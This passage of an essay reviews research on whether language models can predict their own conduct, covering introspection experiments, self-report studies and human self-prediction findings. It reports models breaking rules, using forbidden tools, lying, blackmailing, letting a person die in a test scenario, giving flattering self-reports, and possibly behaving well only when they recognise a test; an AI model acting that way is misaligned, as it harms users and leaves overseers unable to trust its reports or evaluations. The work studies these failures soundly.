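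Without special training, models did about as well at this as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of prompt that were not in the examples. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 70B.

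| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't have come from one being more capable. More examples didn't help much either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving meaningfully after about 10,000.

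In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another company's model. The training data didn't include how its answers to other prompts would change. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorized facts about its old behaviour, its predictions should have stayed closer to that behaviour.

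The researchers suggest a model might do this by simulating itself. To predict the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then pick the "u". This resembles what Katherine did when she imagined holding a baby to find out whether she wanted another child. But a person imagining danger feels only a weak version of the fear, whereas a model given the exact prompt may be able to run much the same process it would use to produce its real answer.

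This seems to work only for short answers. Even after fine-tuning, models could not beat a baseline that always guessed the most common answer when predicting whether a film review they wrote would be positive, or what they would name the main character of a story. They would have to simulate too much text before answering.

The test closest to standing firm also showed no advantage from inside knowledge. Models often give up a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", and the researchers tested whether models could predict when they would do this. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, after training on Llama's record, predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy.

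### Inside knowledge or family resemblance?

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objects to Binder's comparison because a model may predict itself better than a very different model does simply because it resembles itself more closely. To separate resemblance from introspection, a researcher needs to compare a model with another that is almost identical to it.

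A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, and researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open model. Song, Mahowald and Hu gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how strongly each model's probabilities favoured one sentence over the other. They also asked the models questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect on its probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a near-twin, a very similar model. The experiment included such near-twins, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started.

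A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but showed no extra tendency to match its own. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models understood the questions well enough, since both their answers and their probabilities usually favored the grammatical sentence. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next in a text, gave the same result.

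This doesn't refute Binder's finding, because Song, Mahowald and Hu did not fine-tune their models to report on themselves, and Binder's models also did badly before fine-tuning. Song et al. also acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better. But their objection does point to a missing comparison, which is to train a near-twin of Llama to predict Llama.

If models predict themselves by simulation, a model's twin would probably predict it almost as well as it predicts itself. An identical twin might predict what her sister will order at a restaurant by asking herself what she would order, without any access to her sister's mind. Llama's predictions about itself would still contain information that GPT-4o could not get from thousands of examples. But Llama would have this information because it works the same way as the system it is predicting, and it would not need to inspect its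 own workings.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested about ten commercial and open models without fine-tuning them. In one task, a model had to predict the word at a given position in its answer, from first to tenth. In another, it had to work out which of five similar questions had led to a given answer. Across all the tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021).

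However, the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour, as those in Binder's study had, so they lacked the evidence an informed outsider would have. A model that predicts everyone by giving its own answer will also look better at predicting itself. Students did something similar when they used their own price for dancing to guess a classmate's.

In another task, the researchers gave models moral dilemmas with two options and recorded how often each model chose each option after reasoning in writing. They then asked the model to answer immediately, either by predicting what it would choose after reasoning or by simply choosing. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own longer-term behaviour.

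The researchers' analysis of a different model, Qwen3-32B, supports a less introspective explanation. When they asked it to predict its choice, its processing drew on more parts of the dilemma than when they asked it to choose, which they suspect reflects a broader and more careful analysis. If so, the model came closer to its considered choice by considering the dilemma more fully, much as Evans thought people answer questions about their beliefs by looking at the world. This could be a good way to predict a verdict, but it is less useful for predicting conduct, since the model may not act on its verdict.

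Other work from 2026 has mostly found no advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated Binder's comparison with two small models, which had to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. After training on the other's behaviour, each model predicted it as well as the other model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and reports that a model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Predicting one character of a short answer seems to be one of the favourable cases.

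### Stating hidden preferences

Predicting an answer is different from knowing the reasons for it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could report what they give weight to when they choose. Such a report is closer to a claim about character than a prediction is. If courage depends on attitudes, as Webber's account suggests, a person who knows how much weight she gives to a stranger's life and to her own safety knows something important about her courage.

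The researchers invented preferences so that models couldn't guess them from common sense. They created 100 characters who each made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100 for features such as ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character. The examples never included the weights, so a model had to infer from Macbeth's choices that he disliked high ceilings.

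The models learned to choose in roughly the intended way. The researchers used thousands of new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and these estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations where no choices were visible, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
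|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice in reporting weights for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models scored low, which shows that the others were not relying on general knowledge of what people like. The researchers had the models practice on correct reports for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. This practice also improved reports about preferences that the experiment had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, although common sense could help with those. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best result found for people reporting how much weight they give to different factors in their choices is about 0.80.

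The correlations are impressive, but they don't show how the models arrived at their reports. The researchers point out that learning the preferences may also have taught the models to state them. In that case, training gave a model both a tendency to choose condos with low ceilings and the information that Macbeth likes them. The model could retrieve that information without examining how it chooses. The comparison with the original models can't rule this out, because they had learned neither the tendency nor the information.

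An outsider might also have been able to work out the weights from Macbeth's 50 choices. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can report the preferences it learned in training than that it has privileged access to them.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models whose decisions became good long before their reports became faithful, and then the reports improved sharply. If learning to choose automatically taught a model to describe its choices correctly, we would expect decisions and reports to improve more nearly together. But the delay doesn't show that the later reports came from introspection, since the models could have just taken longer to learn the correct description.

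The difference may not matter much to an employer or regulator while the stored description is correct, but it matters if the model's behaviour later changes. A report that depends on the preferences themselves should change with them, while a stored description could go out of date, like the statements novice bomb-disposal operators made before their training.

### Planting a thought

Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on an internal state by changing that state directly and seeing whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with several versions of Claude, a model made by his employer, Anthropic.

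As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it told him about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern representing dust, which he could add to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he could inject thoughts this way and asked whether it detected one.

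A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently said it had detected an injected concept, identified the concept correctly, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. The last condition matters because a model that had already written about dust could infer from its own words that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and location in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

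The model's positive reports were therefore much more informative than its denials. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and the model misses 80% of them and denies noticing anything. Even if it never raises a false alarm, about 44% of its denials will be wrong. Some denials were plainly mistaken. After Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, for example, the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

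Lindsey tested whether the injections made the model more likely to say yes in general, and found that they didn't increase its yes answers to unrelated questions. But the explanation at the start seems to have helped the model a great deal. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. The model often described how the injected thought felt, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details.

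Another of his experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people often defended a choice they hadn't made. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether the model had meant to say that word. In his example, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the visible text, so someone who can alter that activity can make the model misreport what it intended.

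Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that detecting an injection requires information that isn't in the text. But they doubt that this is enough for introspection in a strong sense, which they think also requires the model to represent its internal states as its own. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and it would often be right without monitoring its thoughts in any interesting sense.

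They also suspected that models were detecting only that something was unusual. Lindsey's experiment couldn't test this, because the only unusual trials were the ones with an injection. So they added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject. They couldn't get access to the Claude models, so they used open models.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B at first gave results like Lindsey's, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also often reported an injected thought when Singh and colleagues had only manipulated the prompt. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't tell injected thoughts from manipulated prompts. Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

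A general sensitivity to unusual states would explain why a model answers yes, but not why Opus 4.1 could also name the concept. The injected pattern might explain the naming separately, by making the model more likely to produce the word. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept.

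Neither paper shows what Claude does. The two most capable models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and 4.1, performed best, and newer models may do better. Training may also help. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that it improved reports of simple internal signals, but left open whether models have privileged access without such training.

### A present state and a disposition

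Even a model that detected every injected concept might not know whether it would stand firm. A person can be quite sure that she is hungry, an example from *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), and still have no idea whether she would share her last food in a famine.

When a model answers a question about its disposition, most of the situations that would reveal that disposition are absent. Suppose a model says that it would report a safety fault even if its operator told it to keep quiet. Its actual behavior may depend on how the operator words the instruction, what the model has already agreed to and what it finds in the files it is working with. A one-line question includes none of these details. The model could simulate its reply to that question, but a real case might take hundreds of steps, and Binder's models could not predict even the tone of their own film reviews.

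When researchers do ask models about something like a disposition, the models may answer without using inside knowledge. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome. From the models' activations, they measured how strongly each one leaned towards what it had learned in training and how strongly towards the false statement. They sorted these measurements into three levels and asked the models to predict the level from examples. The two models they tested were right between 42% and 54% of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel matched or beat this, at 50% to 57%, with a simple classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome". Predicting how firmly a model held to its knowledge this accurately therefore didn't require examining the model or even seeing the whole question.

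*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also distinguishes a model's ability to detect its own activations from its ability to predict its behaviour across contexts, and does not find that more capable models are better at predicting their behaviour. A model could therefore become better at reporting its internal states without becoming a better judge of its own character. Researchers can still check what a model says about its character by repeatedly putting it in the situation it describes, which nobody could do for Jones.

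## Do language models act as they say they would?

A simple way to check a model's claims about its conduct is to ask what it would do in a situation, put it in that situation many times and count what it does. Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar did this for nine kinds of behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves*. They also checked whether a model's answer about itself was better than an answer not specific to that model.

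### Nine tests of behaviour

In one test, a model answers an exam question correctly, a user insists that another option is right, and the researchers record how often the model gives in. In two others, the model plays an airline's customer service agent while a customer keeps demanding something the airline forbids. One measures how often the model breaks the rules, and the other measures how often it passes the customer to a human.

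Five more tests measure how often a model does the following:

- uses a forbidden tool under growing pressure
- lies when its instructions push it to
- picks an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points
- treats people differently by age, sex or race in decisions such as loans
- resorts to acts such as blackmail when something threatens its goals

The ninth test measures exam accuracy, which involves no misconduct and serves as a comparison.

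Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each leading model with and without reasoning before it answered, which made twelve entries.

Each test covers a range of situations, such as different exam subjects, and a model misbehaves more in some than in others. For each situation, the researchers asked the model to predict how many times out of 100 it would, for example, change its answer, and then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. This measures ordering accuracy across situations instead of people, so a model does well if it correctly predicts, say, that it gives in more often on law than on algebra. A model that predicts the same rate for every situation scores zero.

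| Information given | Who answered | Whose behaviour the question was about | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the situation | The model | Itself | 0.04 |
| Short description of the situation | The model | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model | Itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4 | The model with that record | 0.28 |
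| Exact test questions | The model | Itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions | The model | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | The other models, averaged | Themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody | – | 0.53 |

### Whose behaviour does the answer describe?

When the models were given only a description, their predictions of where they would behave worse had almost no correlation with their behavior (0.04). Giving them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, so a lack of detail explains part of the failure. But the models did about as well with the same questions when Blandfort and Pawar asked what capable AI agents in general would do. If a model had privileged access to its own tendencies, its predictions should have been better when it was asked about itself.

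Seeing their own records didn't give the models an advantage either. When a model saw how often it had misbehaved in some situations, it predicted how often it would misbehave in the others less accurately than Claude Sonnet 4 did from the same figures. In a follow-up, the six smaller models each read their own record and the others' records. On average, a model predicted no better from its own record than from another model's.

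The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Averaging probably explains some of this, since mistakes peculiar to one model tend to cancel out. In a fairer comparison, which took the answers one model at a time, a model's answers correlated almost as strongly with another model's behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average behaviour of the other models in the same situations, with a correlation of 0.53. Comparing this with the models' own predictions is not entirely fair, because somebody first has to run the other models through the same test. Blandfort and Pawar use the figure mainly to estimate how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. Only about 4% of the measurable variation in exam accuracy was specific to one model, because models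 tend to find the same subjects hard, compared with about 97% for breaking the airline's rules.

Self-knowledge would have been most useful on the airline test, but the models' predictions reached only 0.11 there, even when the models had the test materials. That figure is rough because it is based on seven situations per model and the models saw only the start of each conversation.

The models may know a little about themselves. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the other models' behaviour, a model's predictions from exact questions were still weakly related to its own behaviour (partial correlation 0.12). They point out that a model could achieve this by reading the questions well, without any special knowledge of itself.

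### The difference "you" makes

Asking a model about itself clearly made its answers more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models had the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On the exam, where a high rate is good, models that had only a description predicted a rate 7 points higher for themselves, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

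Epley and Dunning found that people similarly expect better conduct from themselves than from their peers, and are much more accurate about their peers. It is less clear whether models are also more accurate about others. Their predictions from a description were on average 19 points too low for themselves and 7 points too low for AI agents in general. But the errors in the general predictions partly cancelled out, because some were too high and others too low. Their typical size was 27 points, about the same as the 25 points for models' predictions about themselves.

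Asking about AI in general removes much of the flattery, but it doesn't make every figure more accurate. On the test that rewards wrong answers, for example, the models' figures were 2 points too low for themselves and 31 points too high for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they planned.

Language models seem to give a different kind of answer when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar read the replies that differed most and found that the models tended to answer "would you" with a statement of policy and the general question with an estimate of how often the behavior happens. Stating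 a policy can help a person keep to it, but the models often did what they had ruled out.

In the forbidden-tool test, all twelve entries said they would never use the tool. GPT-5.5, with and without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning never did. The other nine did use it, and their predictions were on average 42 points too low. Because all twelve gave the same answer, a company could not have used those answers to choose between them.

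Models could be concealing what they know about themselves. Spelling out the misconduct did make some of them deny it more. One small Gemini model predicted that it would choose the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time, but 0% when the question described this as picking a wrong answer for points.

Blandfort and Pawar tried to make admissions easier by asking each model how many acts on a list it would commit, without having to say which ones. These predictions did not correlate with behaviour. Rewriting the question in slang and adding that models do this all the time produced informative answers from only one model. It therefore seems unlikely that most models were withholding accurate predictions, though the researchers accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

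### Larger models and further training

The study did not find that more capable models know themselves better. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the leading models than for the smaller ones. The margin of error runs from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a modest improvement is still possible. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to give better self-reports, but with so few entries, that trend could easily be chance. When the leading models had the exact questions, their predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched their own. This suggests that any gain came from knowing more about how AI assistants behave in general.

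Developers could also train a model on its own record, as Binder and colleagues did for short answers. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, first measuring how much more readily each model agreed with a statement when agreeing meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They then trained each model to state how often it had answered "yes" to various kinds of question.

All four became better at predicting this tendency in themselves, but the training also changed the tendency. Llama's shifted by about 27 percentage points on average and Gemma's by about 5. The retrained Llama was therefore partly describing its behaviour before the training. Measuring its behaviour again and retraining it would only work if the behaviour changed less each time. Gemma changed so little that its description was nearly up to date after one round.

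Blandfort and Pawar also gave Llama Binder's kind of training, using 30,000 examples. Its accuracy in predicting features of a single answer rose from 46% to 74%, but its self-reports about conduct hardly improved. Their correlation with its actual conduct went from 0.18 to 0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the processing that produces an answer contains information about that answer, which a model can be trained to report, but doesn't contain information about how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. This would explain why Binder's models could predict a letter of their next reply while other models can't say how they usually behave. It is still a hypothesis, and they propose looking for such information inside an open model as the next step.

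The study has other limits. Its nine tests are all public, so the models may have been trained on them, although that should have made prediction easier. The models used little or no reasoning, and each correlation is based on only 7 to 33 situations. Before scoring the final data, Blandfort and Pawar wrote down thirteen results they expected. Nine came out as expected, one partly did and three did not. One of the three was about the leading models, for which the final data could not rule out an improvement as firmly as they had planned. The final data did support the findings that the general question works as well as the personal one and that other models' answers work at least as well as a model's own.

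### Commitments that were mostly kept

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a company's AI assistant keeps behaving the same way when the company replaces the model behind it. They took a statement and a decision from the same conversation, using three open models (GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek) in scenarios from 12 regulated fields.

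At the start of each run, the researchers asked the assistant how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then had to choose between several courses of action, only some of which followed the rules. In most runs it was under pressure from a deadline, a manager or an argument that the rule was pointless. A follow-up message challenged its choice. Another AI model rated the assistant's opening statement from 1 to 5 for commitment and judged whether its final choice followed the rules.

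All 5,760 statements scored 4 or 5, meaning strong or absolute commitment. In the standard version, 2.9% of Gemma's runs, 5.5% of DeepSeek's and 6.2% of GLM's ended in a breach.

These statements were much more accurate than the forecasts in Amsterdam, where nearly two thirds of one group of students said they would report an unethical study and fewer than a tenth of another group did. But an outsider who knew the base rate could have predicted that about 95 runs in 100 would comply, and the statements did not help identify the other five. At these rates, an assistant that made 1,000 such decisions would break the rules between 30 and 60 times, despite stating a strong commitment every time.

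The question itself may partly explain why the statements did not identify the breaches. "I would follow the policy" is almost the only natural answer to it, so the statements varied too little to predict anything. Kang and colleagues suggest that a more specific question, such as one asking the model to recall the policy for the scenario at hand, might separate the runs better, but they did not test this.

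The assistants in the standard version also had a written persona, which described rules as non-negotiable, and three invented memories of resisting pressure. When the researchers removed these, Gemma's breaches rose from about 3% to about 9%. Its statements still scored at least 4 every time, so an operator who relied on them would have missed the increase. The persona and memories made no significant difference to the other two models.

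### Personality questionnaires

The questions so far have been about particular kinds of conduct, but many researchers give models personality questionnaires written for people, with items closer to "I am brave" than to "I would climb down". In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers predict how models behave. They gave 12 models questionnaires on self-control and the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use most often: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

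The models then did tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-association test for social bias, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model's first answer. Another task tested whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that studies of people predict, compared with 50% by chance. The larger models did somewhat better, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, but only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance. The human pattern is a debatable standard, because a model's "extraversion" could reliably predict its behaviour without meaning what it means in a person. But a difference in meaning wouldn't explain why about three quarters of the links were too weak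 to detect.

The models gave fairly consistent answers to the questionnaires. Han and colleagues found that training a raw model to be an assistant makes its answers more consistent. The predictions in *Strangers to Themselves* were also highly repeatable. Getting the same answer from a model ten times is therefore little evidence that the answer is accurate.

Han and colleagues also instructed models to take on an agreeable persona. This greatly raised the models' ratings of their own agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to a user. With compliance, a persona and memories changed Gemma's conduct but not its statements.

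Several of the same researchers have since questioned whether such questionnaires are a fair test. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the Big Five predict specific acts only weakly even in people, and that earlier studies put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with poorly matched contexts. They therefore compare the Big Five with questions about the intention to perform one particular act, which are based on the theory of planned behaviour and predict human behaviour better.

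A single act is a noisy measure of a broad trait. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) partly addresses this problem by averaging over many acts. Kang and colleagues report using 345,000 records of work by agents based on 80 models to derive traits that distinguish one model's conduct from another's, such as how energetically an agent works. The average correlation between these traits and the models' Big Five answers was only 0.11, ignoring sign, and none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even self-reported extraversion and energetic conduct, which ought to go together, correlated at just 0.07.

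Asking about specific habits may work a little better. *AgentHabit* (2026) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about how they usually behave on everyday tasks, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements, and compared their answers with their actual behaviour on 23 of these habits. The answers only partly matched what the models did, and did not reliably identify their most common behaviour.

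### When stated preferences predict behaviour

Models also state preferences, for example between two charities, and these might guide their behaviour even if they predict it poorly. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured models' preferences between entities and tested whether these predicted later behaviour. They studied this because it matters for safety. One worry is that models will sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, which they could do in pursuit of their own goals only if their preferences influenced their behaviour. Earlier experiments had usually told models to act in a certain way, so the results might have shown only that models follow instructions.

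*Strangers to Themselves* lists their paper among several which found that stated preferences or values predict behaviour in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar don't dispute those findings, but they object that such studies never checked how well someone could have predicted the behaviour without asking the model. If nearly all models say they would rather save more lives than fewer, and nearly all act accordingly, then each statement is true and predicts the behaviour, but an observer could have learned the same thing from a different model.

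A forum post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports that every model tested had coherent preferences, and that these were generally similar across models. Most were sensible, such as preferring human lives to animal lives, but some were disturbing, such as valuing people from sub-Saharan African countries much more highly than people from Western Europe.

A user who only wants to know what an assistant will do may not care whether its prediction reflects self-knowledge, as long as the prediction is true. A prediction that doesn't reflect self-knowledge is less useful to a regulator comparing two models, or to anyone who suspects that one model is unlike the rest.

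Preferences may also predict some kinds of behaviour but not others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between what models prefer and what they work for, but allows that models might still seek what they prefer in untested situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences that models expressed in dedicated tasks with their choices in three games that set private gain against the common good. The expressed preferences suggested more concern for other players and the environment than the choices did. However, a model's choices in one game were useful for predicting its choices in another.

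Models also don't always act on their own judgment of what a task requires. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks and a set of tools, such as search engines. In one version, the model could only say which tools the task needed, and in the other it did the task. The table gives the average overlap between the tools a model named or used and the ones the task required. For tasks that required no tools, it gives the percentage in which the model named or used none.

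| | Tools required: judged | Tools required: used | No tool required: judged | No tool required: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 84 | 24 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 97 | 81 | 94 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 94 | 68 | 33 |

When a task required tools, the models' judgements about whether they needed them matched their behaviour fairly closely. When a task required no tools, GPT-5.5 correctly judged this 68% of the time but avoided using them only 33% of the time, so in at least 35% of these tasks it used a tool after judging that it needed none. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake, often saying it needed tools that it then didn't use.

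Li and colleagues asked what the task needed, not what the models themselves would do, so these judgements are not self-predictions. Similarly, a nurse can know that she ought to report a mistake without predicting that she will. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three starker cases, in which a small model finding its way through a maze-like grid correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but chose that direction anyway. These cases show that a model can answer a question correctly and fail to act on the answer, though they don't show how common this is.

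### Tests that a model may recognise

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would outside one, which may be wrong if the model can detect the test. Psychologists hide the purpose of their experiments for the same reason. A job applicant who knew that the interviewer was an actor, for example, might find it easy to object to his questions. To see whether a model would resist pressure when something is at stake, researchers need it to treat the pressure as real.

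Suppose a model would break a rule in 10% of real cases, but it recognises four out of five tests and always follows the rule in those. Researchers would measure a violation rate of 2%. If the model had said "I would never do that", its statement would look almost true.

Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they could not detect whether models noticed that the situations were artificial. This matters most for the models that seemed safest, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which never misbehaved in the scenarios involving blackmail and similar acts. They may really be disposed to behave well there, or they may have noticed that the situations were artificial. Some of the tests include a conspicuous forbidden tool, which could easily reveal that they are tests.

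A test can also mislead even when the model does not recognise it as a test. Blandfort and Pawar had another AI model write new scenarios based on examples from the original tests, to see whether behaviour in the imitations would predict behaviour in the originals. The average correlation was only 0.11. One of the original scenarios gave an agent the chance to let a person die, and in some versions models did so in as many as 85% of runs. The imitations copied its format closely, including the inbox full of emails, but models behaved well in nearly all of them. The imitations rarely recreated the combination of circumstances that had led models to misbehave in the original.

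## How much weight does an untested self-report deserve, and what makes it better?

An employer asks an applicant whether he would report a colleague's fraud, and he says yes. His answer should raise the employer's estimate of the chance that he would report it only if people who would report fraud are more likely to say yes than people who would not. The Amsterdam figures limit how much more likely they can be.

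In *To defy or not to defy*, 64.5% of one group of students said they would report an unethical experimenter, and 9.4% of another group did. At those rates, 645 of 1,000 students would say they would report him, and 94 would actually do so. Even if all 94 were among the 645, only about 15% of the students who said they would report him would do it.

The same limit can be put in terms of odds. Before a student answers, the odds that she would report are 94 to 906. After a yes, they are at most 94 to 551, so the answer has multiplied them by no more than

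$$\frac{94/551}{94/906} = \frac{906}{551} \approx 1.64$$

More generally, if a share *s* of people make a claim and a smaller share *b* would act on it, the claim can multiply the odds that a person would act by at most (1 − *b*)/(*s* − *b*). When everybody makes the claim, this limit is 1 and the claim is worthless as evidence. In Amsterdam, 96.4% of the forecasters said they would refuse or report and 23.5% of the other group did, so "I would not go along with it" could multiply the odds by at most 1.05. If only 20% of students had said they would report the experimenter, a yes could have multiplied the odds by as much as 8.5.

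These figures assume that the students who faced the experimenter would have made the same forecasts as the other group, a separate sample from the same university. The reporting rate is also uncertain, since only 14 of the 149 students reported him. If the true reporting rate were 15%, the maximum share of people who keep their word would rise from 15% to 23%, though the multiplier would still be only about 1.7. The calculation also assumes that saying "I would report him" doesn't make a person more likely to do it.

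An admission of doubt can be much stronger evidence than a claim of courage. Of the 100 imaginary train passengers, 30% would intervene, compared with 35% of those who said they would and 10% of those who said they wouldn't. An applicant who says he might keep quiet about fraud has probably told the employer more than one who says he would speak up. But if the employer rejects everyone who admits this, applicants will soon learn not to admit it.

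### Asking a better question

Dunning recommends asking what other people would do in the same situation, or letting someone who knows a little about us make the prediction. That would have worked well for predicting daffodil purchases and voting, but not for Milgram's experiment, where people misjudged others too. Asking about other people also gives the employer little help in choosing between two applicants, who may have the same view of people in general but would act differently themselves. A count of what people did in similar cases, if one exists, is better than anyone's opinion.

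A person's own record is the other obvious place to look. Osberg and Shrauger identified five kinds of information that people said they used to predict their own behaviour. Both a comparison of people who relied on different kinds and an experiment favoured past behaviour and general character.

People often neglect their past record when they plan. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. They imagined how the work would go instead of recalling how it had gone before, and they explained past delays in ways that made those delays seem irrelevant.

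Eric Spangenberg studied health club members who had not used the club for at least a month. He asked some of them whether they would go in the next week, and 61% said they would, though a month's absence should have made most of them doubtful. Only 7% of the members he didn't ask went that week.

In such cases it may be better to ask people what they have done than what they will do. Before a minor election in Washington State, researchers asked people who had seldom voted whether they would vote the next day. Three quarters said yes, but few of them voted. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, suspect that many of these people knew they probably wouldn't vote and gave the respectable answer. That would have been harder to do if the question had been "How many of the last five elections did you vote in?" Someone who has never discovered a fraud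 has no record of how he responds to one, but the employer can still ask when he last told a manager something she didn't want to hear.

Asking about a situation instead of a trait makes a claim easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings correlated somewhat more strongly with performance when they were about specific tasks than when they were general. But the Amsterdam forecasters read a detailed description of the situation and were still badly wrong. *To defy or not to defy* suggests that people may be able to predict their own behavior from a description of a familiar situation, but that the important features of an unfamiliar one are hard to imagine.

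Asking for a comparison may also help. *Strangers to Themselves* found that language models' answers correlated with their conduct at 0.22 when they were asked which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, and at 0.04 when they were asked for a rate. A comparison doesn't require the model to state an incriminating number. An employer could ask an applicant whether he would find it harder to report a friend or a boss, though it is a guess that this would work as well with people.

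### Telling people that the test is real

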